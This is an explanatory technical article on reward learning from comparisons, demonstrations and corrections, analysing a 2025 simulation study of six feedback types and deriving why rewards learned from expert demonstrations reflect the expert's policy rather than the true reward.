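# Learning rewards from demonstrations and corrections: why feedback that comes from an expert's policy departs from the true reward

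## Rewards, policies and the kinds of feedback a machine can learn from

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers how to score behaviour from what people say about behaviour or from how they behave. Researchers use it when nobody can write down the scoring rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Most people can tell a good attempt from a bad one, but hardly anyone could write a formula that does this from a robot's sensor readings.

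A robot with muddy wheels has to carry a parcel from the door of a room to a desk. The direct route crosses a pale rug, and another route goes around it. Suppose the owner's wishes amount to 10 points for reaching the desk, minus 1 for every move and another 6 for crossing the rug. The direct route takes three moves and scores 1, while the longer route takes five and scores 5.

An owner who watches both attempts and names the better one (a comparison) uses those points to judge them. If the owner instead drives the robot round the rug by remote control (a demonstration), the only information is the path. A perfect driver would take the same path for any rug penalty above 2 points, so the path cannot show whether the penalty is 6 or 600. If the owner steers badly and follows the wall for seven moves, nothing in the path marks the extra moves as a mistake. The same problems arise when the owner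 lets the robot set off and then replaces its attempt with a better one (a correction). How far does a reward learned from demonstrations or corrections depart from the expert's actual reward, and when does the difference matter?

### States, actions and what they are worth

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. The definitions here follow *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023). A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as the robot standing at the door. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as setting off towards the rug. The state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A *reward function* R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step from state s to state s′ by action a, such as −1 for a move over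 bare floor or −7 for a move across the rug. The *true reward* is the reward function that scores behaviour as the person wants it scored. A *policy* π(a | s), such as "at the door, always go round", gives the probability of each action in each state.

A *trajectory* is a whole run of states and actions, and a *segment* is a short stretch of one. The *return* of either is the sum of its rewards,

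$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The delivery ends after a few moves, so γ can stay at 1 here, and the dry route returns −1 −1 −1 −1 +9 = 5.

A return is known only after a run, so judging a state beforehand requires an expected return. The *value* V<sub>π</sub>(s) is the expected return from following policy π from state s onwards, and Q<sub>π</sub>(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The *advantage*, A<sub>π</sub>(s, a) = Q<sub>π</sub>(s, a) − V<sub>π</sub>(s), measures how much better action a is than the policy's average in that state, counting later rewards.

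Suppose the robot cannot turn back once it has chosen a route. If it chooses by tossing a coin at the door, the value of standing there is 3, the advantage of going round is +2 and that of heading for the rug is −2. Under the best policy, the value is 5 and the advantages are 0 and −4. The first move on either route crosses bare floor and has a reward of −1. So the advantage of a move can differ widely from its reward and, unlike the reward, depends on the policy.

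A *reward model* is a function, now usually a neural network, that people train on feedback to output rewards, called the *learned reward*. After training on enough comparisons, the network might give crossing the rug a reward of −6.5, while the owner gives it −7. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, using an assumed link between the two. For example, an observer sees the owner drive round the rug every time and concludes that mud on it carries a penalty of more than 2 points.

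In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell posed the problem of inferring a reward from optimal behaviour. They recognised its central difficulty, that many different rewards make any observed policy optimal, even a reward of zero everywhere. They chose among these rewards with heuristics that favour those under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) instead computed a probability distribution over the candidate rewards.

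### From rewards to choices

Learning from people's judgements requires a formula that links reward to judgement. The common one comes from Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden strength p > 0, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p<sub>i</sub>/(p<sub>i</sub> + p<sub>j</sub>). As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it is common to write each strength as the exponential of a score that can take any value. Christiano and colleagues let the score of a segment σ be its summed reward, without discounting, which gives

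$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{G(\sigma^1)}}{e^{G(\sigma^1)} + e^{G(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(\sigma^1) - G(\sigma^2))}}.$$

The probability of preferring one route to another depends only on the difference between their returns. If the returns are equal, each route has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the chance for the route with the higher return to 73 per cent, and the dry route's lead of 4 points raises it to 98 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings is used to estimate the probability that one will beat the other.

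Training uses the formula to infer rewards from the recorded judgements, adjusting the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit them as closely as possible. Adding the same amount to both returns changes no prediction, so the data don't determine the reward's zero point. The 2017 team therefore normalised the model's outputs to a mean of zero. They also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, because people still make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. Reward models for language models use the same formula, with two answers to a prompt instead of two clips.

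For behaviour, the corresponding formula is the *Boltzmann-rational* policy,

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta A^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta A^*(s,a')}},$$

where A* is the advantage under the best policy and β is the rationality coefficient. Better actions are more likely, and β sets how much more. At the door, an expert with β = 1 goes round 98 per cent of the time, one with β = 0.25 does so 73 per cent of the time, and one with β = 0 picks at random. As β grows without limit the expert never errs. Many papers put Q* in place of A*. The policy is the same, because the two differ by V*(s), which is equal for every action in the state and cancels from the fraction.

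### Changing the reward without changing the best policy

Two reward functions can differ at almost every step and still recommend the same behaviour. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is the simple case. *Potential shaping* is the other standard one. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, the potential, and replace the reward with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

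The agent gains the potential of each state it enters and loses the potential of each state it leaves. If the square that the robot reaches after two moves on the dry route has a potential of 4 and every other square has a potential of 0, the rewards along that route change from −1, −1, −1, −1, +9 to −1, +3, −5, −1, +9, and the total is still 5.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the general argument in a few lines. Along any trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, so that only two survive:

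$$G'(\tau) = G(\tau) + \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The last term depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not choose. The middle term goes to zero over an infinite run if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, or is zero at the end of a finite task if terminal states have zero potential. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies does not change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Φ(s) as credit assigned to state s, which is subtracted from the return of every trajectory that starts there.

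Ng, Harada and Russell proved this result in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), along with a converse: any other change to the reward, apart from positive scaling, can make the best policy worse in some environment, unless one knows more about the environment in advance. Shaping also preserves the differences in value between actions in the same state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the shaped Q-function as Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), where the offset doesn't depend on the action. Advantages therefore stay the same, as does the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational expert. But the returns of segments can change. In the example, the return of the first two moves of the dry route changes from −2 to +2, so someone judging short clips could notice a change that doesn't affect how the expert drives.

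### Feedback as a choice among options

Comparisons, demonstrations and corrections look unlike one another, and researchers at first built separate methods for each. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put them into a single form. A person who gives feedback picks an option c from a set of options C, and a grounding function ψ maps each option to robot behaviour. The person picks approximately by reward:

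$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}},$$

with r(ψ(c)) the total reward of the behaviour that c stands for. If C holds two segments and β is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

This form is useful when the options are not explicit. For example, a person who presses a robot's off switch could have left it alone. Pressing it stands for the trajectory so far followed by the robot standing still, and leaving it alone stands for what the robot was about to do. The press is therefore a comparison between two trajectories, even though the person never stated a preference between them.

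Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form by assuming that a person settles for good enough and on average falls short of the best option by some fixed amount. Of all the probability distributions with that average shortfall, the exponential one has the highest entropy, so it makes no further assumptions about the person. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. This model is still standard, but *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that a single fixed β treats people's errors as even noise and cannot represent systematic bias.

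The table below describes the kinds of feedback at issue. Corrections have two rows because the literature uses the word for two different sets of options.

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option stands for | What a choice by a person who never errs implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two segments on show | The segment itself | The chosen segment returns at least as much as the other |
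| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself | The one shown returns at least as much as any other |
| Correction by a push | Every push the person could have given at that moment | The learner's trajectory, bent to follow the push | No other push would have given a better trajectory |
| Correction by replacement | The learner's attempt and the improved version | The trajectory itself | The improved version returns at least as much as the attempt |

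The push comes from work on robot arms. A person pushes the arm at one moment, and the grounding function maps that push to the trajectory closest to the original that has the same endpoints and passes through the new position, so one push bends the whole movement smoothly. Jeon and colleagues call the replacement version "improvement" and note that it is essentially a comparison. Current work often interprets corrections this way. For example, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats a correction as a localised comparison between the improved trajectory and the learner's own.

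Every row has the same hidden reward function in the exponent, but the list of alternatives in the denominator changes, and this matters a good deal. Suppose the delivery example also includes the seven-move route along the wall, which returns 3. With β at 1, a judge who compares the dry route with the rug route picks the dry one with probability 0.98, while an expert who chooses among all three routes shows the dry one with probability 0.87. The judge's answer supports one inequality about the reward, while the expert's demonstration supports two, or millions in a real task with millions of possible trajectories.

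Jeon and colleagues illustrate the effect with a rug in a small grid world. In their comparison, one path crosses the rug and the other goes around it. Choosing the path around is evidence against rewards that favour the rug, but it gives no information about the goal because both paths reach it. A demonstration of the path around does give information about the goal, because the alternatives include paths that never reach it. A correction gives no information about the goal, because every corrected path ends there.

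That extra information depends on an assumption about which options the demonstrator chose from, because nobody observes that set, unlike the two options in a comparison. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists this as a limitation of the demonstration model, which requires complete information about the available choices. A wrong guess about those choices can lead to a wrong reward.

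### Feedback from the reward and feedback from a policy

People who drive a robot, or programs that stand in for them, choose one action at a time, based on where it leads. The shared form also obscures this, because it describes a demonstrator as someone who surveys all trajectories and picks one by its total reward. Jeon and colleagues allow for step-by-step choice in a footnote, with a variant in which the options are actions and Q* replaces the reward.

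Researchers who simulate feedback have to make the difference between preferences and demonstrations explicit. In *MAVRL* (2026), a method for learning from several kinds of feedback, the code simulates a preference by adding up the rewards in each of two segments, dividing each sum by the segment's length and applying the Bradley–Terry formula. To simulate a demonstration, the code needs Q*, the optimal action values, which come from solving the whole task. It then builds a Boltzmann-rational policy from Q* and runs that policy.

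In the door example, if each recording is cut after the first move, a judge who adds up only the rewards in the clip finds −1 on both sides and has no preference. An expert with β = 1 still sets off round the rug 98 times in 100. Suppose an engineer trains a reward model on the expert's first moves as if they were a judge's preferences between one-move clips. The model has to rate setting off towards the rug about 4 points below setting off round it to fit odds of 98 to 2. The true reward for the two moves is identical, so the model has learned the gap of about 4 points in advantage as a difference in reward.

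Feedback can be computed directly from the reward, or it can come from a policy that the reward has shaped. Demonstrations from such a policy are useful because they reflect the reward, but they also reflect the expert's foresight and limits. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of feedback in simulation. They found that the rewards learned from demonstrations and corrections matched the true reward least, which they attributed to "dependence on expert policy rather than direct derivation from ground-truth". Their experts were trained programs that performed well, whereas a person may have no usable policy at all. Christiano and colleagues turned to comparisons partly because some robots have so many joints, and bodies so unlike ours, that people can recognise good movement but cannot demonstrate it.

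## The 2025 experiment that compared six kinds of feedback

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons, and Metz and colleagues tested whether other kinds of feedback work as well. They wrote software that produces six kinds of feedback about the same behaviour, trained a separate reward model on each kind, and then trained new agents on the learned rewards. Among other results, they found that the rewards learned from demonstrations and corrections matched the true reward poorly. The meaning of this result depends on how the software generated the demonstrations and corrections, which differs in several ways from how people produce them.

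### Tasks, experts and segments

The experiment used ten simulated tasks. Six come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and require a jointed body to run, hop or swim: HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Swimmer, Ant, Hopper and Humanoid. In another task a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, and in the remaining three a car merges into traffic, drives along a highway or gets through a roundabout. Each task's built-in reward function served as the true reward.

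For each task, the team trained five agents on the true reward with different random seeds and kept the four with the highest scores as experts. They also needed weaker behaviour to give feedback on, so they ran 20 checkpoints, which are copies of the agents saved at different stages of training. The resulting mix of clumsy and competent behaviour stood in for the learner's. The team cut it into 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps. They built five datasets for each task because chance affects which segments end up in a dataset.

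### Simulating the six kinds of feedback

As a made-up example, suppose the discounted returns of the HalfCheetah segments run from 0 to 200, with a standard deviation of 40, and one learner segment has a return of 130.

The software rates the segment by dividing the range of returns into ten bins of equal width and scoring the segment by its bin. The bins are 20 points wide here, so the segment gets a 7. For a comparison, the software takes two learner segments and labels the one with the higher return as preferred. It drops pairs whose returns differ by less than a tenth of the standard deviation (4 points here), so it would compare the segment with one that returns 90 but not with one that returns 132.

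Corrections take more work. The simulator has saved the exact state in which the learner's segment began, and the software puts the body back into that state. Each of the four experts then takes over for the length of a segment. If their runs return 120, 145, 150 and 170, the software records the run worth 170 as better than the learner's segment, worth 130. If no expert beats 130, it records nothing.

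The demonstrations are the same expert runs that appear in the corrections, stored a second time without the learner's segments. The run worth 170, for example, is both part of a correction and a demonstration by itself. People usually demonstrate a task from beginning to end, but these demonstrations last at most 50 steps and start wherever a half-trained learner happened to be. Metz and colleagues note that an expert that starts from a failure may only manage to recover from it, so some demonstrations have low returns.

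Descriptions assign a value to a type of situation. The software groups all the steps in the dataset, up to 500,000, into 10,000 clusters of similar states and actions. Each description gives a cluster's average state, action and true reward. A person might say, "leaning this far forward at this speed is worth 3 points". For a descriptive preference, the software picks two clusters at random and marks the one with the higher average reward as preferred.

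### Fitting the reward models

The reward model predicts a reward r̂ for every step. When the feedback is a number, training minimises the squared error between that number and the model's prediction. For a rating v of a segment σ, the prediction is the sum over the segment:

$$L_{\text{number}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\sigma}\Big(v(\sigma) - \sum_{t \in \sigma}\hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2.$$

A description works the same way, with a single averaged step in place of the segment. When the feedback names a better segment σ⁺ and a worse one σ⁻, training uses the Bradley–Terry formula:

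$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\sum_{(\sigma^+,\sigma^-)} \log \hat P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-),$$

where P̂ is the probability that the formula gives when applied to the predicted rewards. A pair adds 0.69 to this loss if the model gives both segments the same return, and 0.02 if it puts the better one 4 points ahead.

A demonstration doesn't come with a worse segment to compare it with, so the team generated one by running random policies. In their trials, random behaviour worked better than other weak behaviour. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) instead ranks each demonstration above the learner's own behaviour, and keeps sampling that behaviour during training so that the demonstrations are compared with behaviour that improves over time.

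| Feedback | What the reward model trains on | Where the label comes from | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | One learner segment and a score from 1 to 10 | Its true return | Squared error |
| Comparison | Two learner segments, from any two starting states | Their true returns | Pairwise |
| Demonstration | The best expert run and a random run | The assumption that the expert's run is better | Pairwise |
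| Correction | The best expert run and the learner's segment from the same state | Their true returns | Pairwise |
| Description | The average step of one cluster | Its average true reward | Squared error |
| Descriptive preference | The average steps of two clusters | Their average true rewards | Pairwise |

Every reward model was a six-layer neural network, trained with the same settings for each kind of feedback. The team then froze each model and trained a new agent with the settings they had used for the experts, but with the model's predictions in place of the task's rewards. They scored the trained agent by the true reward.

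### How closely the learned rewards matched the true one

Nearly all the reward models fitted their own feedback well, with low errors on held-out feedback. So a model that departs from the true reward has usually still learned its feedback accurately.

Metz and colleagues computed the correlation between the learned and true rewards on separate validation data. In the MuJoCo tasks, the rewards learned from ratings, comparisons, descriptions and descriptive preferences all correlated highly with the true reward. The rewards learned from demonstrations and corrections correlated less well.

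The experiment did not test the six kinds of feedback under equal conditions. Each description gives the model the true reward of a small region, averaged over about 50 steps, and the model receives 10,000 descriptions. This nearly guarantees a high correlation, and no person could supply such numbers. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect in practice. Ratings are less direct, but they are still rounded versions of the true return. The fairest contrast is between comparisons, corrections and demonstrations, because all three use the pairwise loss on segments of the same maximum length.

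### What agents did with the learned rewards

Across the MuJoCo tasks, Metz and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a learned reward's correlation with the true reward and the score of the agent trained on it. In Ant, the learned rewards correlated highly with the true reward, but agents trained on them scored well below agents trained on the true reward. In Humanoid, the correlations were lower than in the other MuJoCo tasks, but agents came close to the experts' scores, particularly with rewards learned from demonstrations. The choice of measure may explain part of the discrepancy, because changes to a reward that don't change the best policy, such as potential shaping, can still lower the correlation.

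Overall, agents trained on descriptions and descriptive preferences scored highest. Demonstrations scored highest in Swimmer, although the agents did much worse there than with the true reward. In three environments, agents trained on some kinds of feedback matched the experts. Metz and colleagues emphasise that in each environment, at least one other kind of feedback did as well as comparisons or better.

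The team didn't expect agents to surpass the experts easily, because a reward model's predictions are reliable only for behaviour that resembles its training data, and that data contained nothing better than the experts' behaviour. The results mostly matched this expectation.

*MAVRL*, a 2026 paper by some of the same researchers, also shows in grid worlds that a learned reward's distance from the true reward is an unreliable guide to performance. Its distance measure ignores potential shaping and positive scaling, and its performance scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for a nearly optimal one. In a grid with a cliff, the reward learned from demonstrations alone was farther from the true reward than the one learned from comparisons alone (0.651 against 0.614), but its agent scored higher (80 against 59). In a grid with a trap, the demonstration reward was again farther away (0.708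 against 0.627), and its agent scored lower (47 against 78). These rewards were learned from either one demonstration or 64 comparisons, so the results don't establish which kind of feedback is better in general.

### Adding mistakes to the feedback

The labels described so far contained no errors. To imitate human mistakes, Metz and colleagues added random noise of adjustable strength. At a noise level of 0.5, they altered ratings with noise from a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, cut off to keep scores between 1 and 10. For comparisons and corrections, they added noise to the returns and relabelled each pair using the noisy values. Pairs with similar returns switch order most often, much as people make more mistakes when two options are close.

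The team treated demonstrations differently, adding random noise to the recorded states and actions of each expert run rather than running the expert again with worse control. The result is more like a blurred recording of a good driver than a recording of a bad one, because a bad driver drifts off course and then has to act from there, which the added noise does not reproduce. The team describe this method as a simplification.

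More noise generally lowered the correlation with the true reward. In HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the correlation fell most for ratings and comparisons and less for descriptions. It changed less for demonstrations, but it was low to begin with. Because of how the software added the noise, this smaller change is weak evidence about how well reward learning works with poor demonstrators.

Noise often affected the agents' scores less than the correlations, though Swimmer was among the more sensitive tasks. Moderate noise sometimes improved the scores, particularly with corrections, although it made the reward models less accurate. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise acts like label smoothing, a technique that keeps a network from becoming too certain of its training labels. If noise scrambles the pairs that were nearly tied, the model has to rely on pairs with a clear difference.

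How the software selects pairs makes this explanation more plausible. It removes near-ties from the comparisons but keeps them among the corrections, where an expert run that scores 0.01 points higher than the learner's counts as much as one that scores 50 points higher. Without noise, the pairwise loss trains the model to separate the two runs in each pair as widely as it can, whatever the true gap.

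### Combining the reward models

The team also tested whether combining the six reward models would improve results. The models' outputs were on different scales, so the team first standardised each one with a running mean and standard deviation. One version then took the plain average. The other gave more weight at each step to models with higher certainty, measured by how closely each model's four overlapping sub-networks agreed.

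In HalfCheetah, the combined reward did as well as the best single kind of feedback and much better than the average of the six. In Walker2d, it did no better than that average, and sometimes worse. Metz and colleagues list imperfect estimates of certainty as one possible weakness. Sub-networks trained on the same one-sided feedback can agree with one another and all be wrong, and this weighting would then give their shared estimate more weight.

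Some earlier trial runs suggest that it matters which kinds of feedback are combined. These runs used an older version of HalfCheetah and tested five kinds of feedback, all except descriptive preferences, on single steps. Corrections performed worst on their own. Every pair without corrections did better than either kind alone, and combinations of three without corrections also improved a good deal. A combination of four that included corrections did relatively poorly, and the team thought the corrections might be the reason.

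This is weak evidence against corrections because it comes from one task with four training runs per setting, and a correction to a single step can show little of where a better action leads. The reported results of the main experiment cover only the full set of six kinds of feedback, so they don't show whether leaving out corrections helps when the feedback covers whole segments.

### Does dependence on the expert explain the gap?

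Metz and colleagues attribute the lower correlations to the expert policy, but they ran no experiment that isolates its effect, such as varying the experts' skill while keeping everything else the same. Corrections differ from comparisons in several ways, any of which could explain the lower correlations.

One obvious possible explanation is that the experts were not good enough. The paper defines the expert policy as the one that maximises the true reward, but no such policy was available for any of the tasks. The team call this mismatch the biggest limitation of their simulation. The four Walker2d experts scored from 3,717 to 5,860, a spread of more than 50 per cent. In the other five MuJoCo tasks the spread was at most about 13 per cent, but experts can score alike and still be far from the best possible. The top HalfCheetah expert reached 5,550 after a million training steps. *Hyperspherical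 Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an average of 10,484 for SAC, a standard algorithm, after the same number of steps on the previous version of that task.

The experts' lack of skill doesn't by itself explain why corrections did worse. It does limit the data, which include no cheetah running twice as fast as the experts' cheetah. The reward model therefore has to extrapolate to score such running. But comparisons between learner segments don't include fast running either, and the rewards learned from them correlated highly with the true reward.

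Wrong labels can't explain it either. The software kept a correction only if its true return was higher than the original segment's, so every label agreed with the true reward when no noise was added. The loss is also the same as for comparisons, so these corrections differ from perfectly labeled comparisons only in the choice of pairs. The problem must therefore come from that choice, which depends on the expert policy because it determines the better segment in every pair.

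Comparisons pair runs from learners of every level, while a correction always pairs an expert's run with a learner's. A reward model trained on corrections can therefore get many pairs right by rewarding whatever distinguishes the experts' style of movement, whether or not it affects the true reward. The corrections also differ from the comparisons in their near-ties.

The remaining difference is that both halves of a correction start from the same state. If the cheetah is lying on its back, a correction shows which way of moving is better from that position. Unless the expert manages to turn it over, neither half contains upright running, so the pair can't show directly how much more reward upright running would earn. A comparison can pair an upright segment from one run with an upside-down segment from another.

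*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* examines this restriction for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow down the possible rewards the most, followed by corrections and then demonstrations. Comparisons can relate any two trajectories, while corrections and demonstrations relate only trajectories that start in the same state. With only five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations narrow down the possible rewards the most, since each one stands for many comparisons.

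Metz and colleagues' demonstrations lose most of that advantage, because the reward model only has to score each one above random behaviour. Almost any sensible movement meets that standard, so the comparison gives little information about which sensible movement is best. The software also doesn't check the labels on demonstrations against the true reward, although it does for corrections. An expert that starts from a hopeless position could in principle get a lower return than a random run that starts from a good one, though this is probably rare.

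Demonstrations and corrections use the same expert runs as the better half of each pair, so any consistent difference between them must come from the worse half, which is random behaviour for demonstrations and the learner's own attempt for corrections. The team could have measured how much of the gap comes from the common starting state in corrections by pairing the same expert runs with learner segments from unrelated states. They could also have estimated the effect of expert skill by repeating the corrections with weaker experts and the same filter.

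All the feedback in the experiment was simulated by software, and Metz and colleagues name feedback from real people as a next step. The simulation favored corrections in particular, because it chose the best of four expert attempts by true return and discarded any that did not improve on the learner. Someone correcting a real robot usually makes one attempt, and nobody can use the true reward to discard it if it makes things worse.

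## What a reward model learns from demonstrations

Metz and colleagues ranked every demonstration above a random run, however good either was, so the reward model can learn about the task only from how often the expert and the random policy produce each kind of behaviour. The learned reward that best fits these labels has an exact formula, which compares the expert's policy with the random one and contains no separate term for the true reward.

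### The reward that fits the labels best

Let p<sub>E</sub>(σ) be the probability that the expert produces segment σ. Let p<sub>R</sub>(σ) be the same probability for the *reference policy*, which supplies the worse half of every pair. Now take any two segments, σ and σ′. A pair with σ as the expert's half and σ′ as the reference half turns up with probability p<sub>E</sub>(σ)p<sub>R</sub>(σ′). The same two segments turn up the other way round with probability p<sub>E</sub>(σ′)p<sub>R</sub>(σ). Among all pairs of these two segments, the share in which σ has the "better" label is

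$$\frac{p_E(\sigma)\,p_R(\sigma')}{p_E(\sigma)\,p_R(\sigma') + p_E(\sigma')\,p_R(\sigma)}.$$

The pairwise loss for these two segments is lowest when the model's predicted probability equals that share. In the Bradley–Terry model the prediction depends only on the difference between the learned returns Ĝ, so the difference has to be

$$\hat G(\sigma) - \hat G(\sigma') = \log\frac{p_E(\sigma)}{p_R(\sigma)} - \log\frac{p_E(\sigma')}{p_R(\sigma')}.$$

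A single function meets this condition for every pair at once:

$$\hat G(\sigma) = \log\frac{p_E(\sigma)}{p_R(\sigma)} + c,$$

where c is any constant. The learned return of a segment is the log of how many times likelier the expert is to produce it than the reference policy.

In the delivery example, an expert with β = 1 who chooses among the three routes takes the dry one in 86.7 per cent of runs, the one along the wall in 11.7 per cent and the one over the rug in 1.6 per cent. Suppose the reference policy takes each route a third of the time. Among pairs of one dry run and one rug run, the label then favours the dry run 98 per cent of the time, and the model learns the true lead of 4 points. It can infer the size of the lead only because 2 per cent of the labels wrongly favour the rug run, which would not happen if the expert never crossed the rug.

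In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) prove the same formula for a language model that learns from a stronger model's answers. Their theorem assumes that the set of possible answers is finite, that both models give every answer a positive probability, and that the scoring function can take any form. The constant may differ from prompt to prompt, because the proof compares only answers to the same prompt.

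The idea predates its use in reward learning. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (2018) trains a model to pick out one real data point from among K artificial ones, and shows that the estimates converge to the right values for any K, including the pairwise case, K = 1. The method subtracts the log-probability of the artificial data from the score, so the learned part describes only the real data. Other pairwise losses can behave differently. In *Bayes-Optimal Scorers for Bipartite Ranking*, Menon and Williamson (2014) found that the best score for ranking one group above another is hard to determine in general, though easy in some special cases.

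### The reference policy affects the learned reward

Since p<sub>R</sub> is in the formula, the learned reward changes when the engineer compares the expert with different behaviour. Ma and colleagues give an example with two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher gives A 80 per cent of the time and the student 20 per cent, so A's learned reward exceeds B's by log 16, or about 2.77. If the engineer mixes in some of the student's older answers, so that A makes up 35 per cent of the reference answers, the difference drops to 2.01, even though the teacher's answers are the same.

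A strong reference policy can even reverse the ranking. Suppose the reference policy in the delivery example takes the dry route 99 per cent of the time and each of the others 0.5 per cent of the time. The expert takes the dry route only 87 per cent of the time, less often than the reference policy does. The learned returns become −0.13 for the dry route, 1.16 for the rug and 3.16 for the wall. The best route gets the lowest return because the model rewards routes that the expert takes more often than the reference policy does.

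This may help explain why random behaviour worked better as the reference than other weak behaviour in Metz and colleagues' trials. A uniformly random policy favours no action, so the ratio reflects only the expert's habits. A half-trained agent has already picked up some good habits, which lowers the ratio when the expert shows them too. The team didn't test this explanation.

### From segments to actions

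A policy doesn't choose its segments directly. The probability of a segment is the probability of its starting state, times the probability of each action given the state, times the probability of each next state given the action. If the expert and the reference policy start from the same mix of states and act in the same world, the starting and next-state probabilities are identical for both and cancel from the ratio. Only the actions remain:

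$$\hat G(\sigma) = \sum_{t}\big[\log \pi_E(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_R(a_t \mid s_t)\big] + c.$$

This is already a sum over steps, so a reward model that scores single steps can represent it, with

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s) - \log \pi_R(a \mid s).$$

The physics of the task has dropped out of the formula, and the true reward affects the result only through π<sub>E</sub>.

If the expert's segments and the reference segments have different distributions of starting states, another term remains: the log of the ratio of how often the expert's segments start in a given state to how often the reference segments do. The reward model in Metz and colleagues' experiment can therefore lower its loss by learning to recognise starting positions, unless the random runs start in each position as often as the demonstrations do.

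The cancellation also fails if someone sorts the segments by outcome. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) applies the Bradley–Terry loss to medical records, ranking those of experts and stable patients above those of patients who went into shock. Two patients can receive identical treatment and end up in different groups because one was luckier, so the probability of each next state, given the current state and treatment, differs between the groups. The ratio then includes luck and any unrecorded severity of illness along with the doctors' choices, and a reward model can mistake luck or milder illness for good treatment.

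### One choice among three options

A task with a single decision shows how much the result depends on the expert. The three options have true rewards of 10, 9 and 0, and the reference policy picks each a third of the time. The table gives the log-ratio for each option under three experts, with the constant set to zero.

| Expert | Option worth 10 | Option worth 9 | Option worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
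| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | 0.79 | −0.21 | −9.21 |
| Always picks the best | 1.10 | Falls without limit | Falls without limit |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1, but unable to take the best option | Falls without limit | 1.10 | −7.90 |

The Boltzmann-rational expert picks the options with probabilities 0.731, 0.269 and 0.00003. The learned rewards reproduce the true gaps of 1 and 9 points, so here the expert's policy contains all the information that a comparison would. But learning the second gap takes a lot of data, because the expert picks the worthless option only about once in 30,000 tries. A set of 10,000 demonstrations would have a 72 per cent chance of not including that option, and the model would then have no evidence for the size of the gap.

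The expert who always picks the best option provides no evidence about either gap. The options worth 9 and 0 appear only as reference behaviour, and they lose every comparison with the expert's choice. Lowering their scores further always reduces the loss, so no finite scores minimise it. In practice, the scores stop falling because of something else, such as a penalty on large rewards or the end of training. For example, with a penalty of 0.005 times the sum of the squared rewards, both losing options end up 3.4 points below the winner. Making the penalty a hundred times smaller increases the gap to 7.2 points. The options worth 9 and 0 get the same score as each other in both cases, and the penalty alone determines how far they fall below the winner.

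The last expert knows that the first option is best but can't take it, perhaps because the expert is too slow. The second option now looks best to the reward model. The first option appears only in the reference behaviour, so its score falls without limit and ends up below that of the worthless option. If the reference policy couldn't take the first option either, the training data wouldn't contain it, and its score would depend on how the network generalised.

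In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) explain that methods that maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations tend to assign high rewards to actions that the demonstrators take often, whether or not those actions are optimal. They also construct cases with several imperfect demonstrators in which a maximum-entropy method and a ranking method each keep an error above a fixed size, however much data of that kind they are given. Yet the same demonstrations, combined with a known limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal performance, almost determine which rewards make the best policy optimal.

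### Long segments hardly overlap

The formula has a finite solution whenever the expert and the reference policy can both produce every segment. With long segments, this condition can hold in theory but fail in practice.

In a task with two actions at every step, an expert might take the better one 90 per cent of the time while the reference policy chooses between them with equal probability. Over 50 steps, the log-ratio then averages about +18 for the expert's segments and −26 for the reference segments. To match the formula, a reward model would have to separate the two by about 44 points. But at a separation of 10 points, each pair adds only 0.00005 to the loss, so further training can barely reduce it. The model's rewards therefore stay far below the correct scale, and many rewards that differ in their details fit the labels almost equally well.

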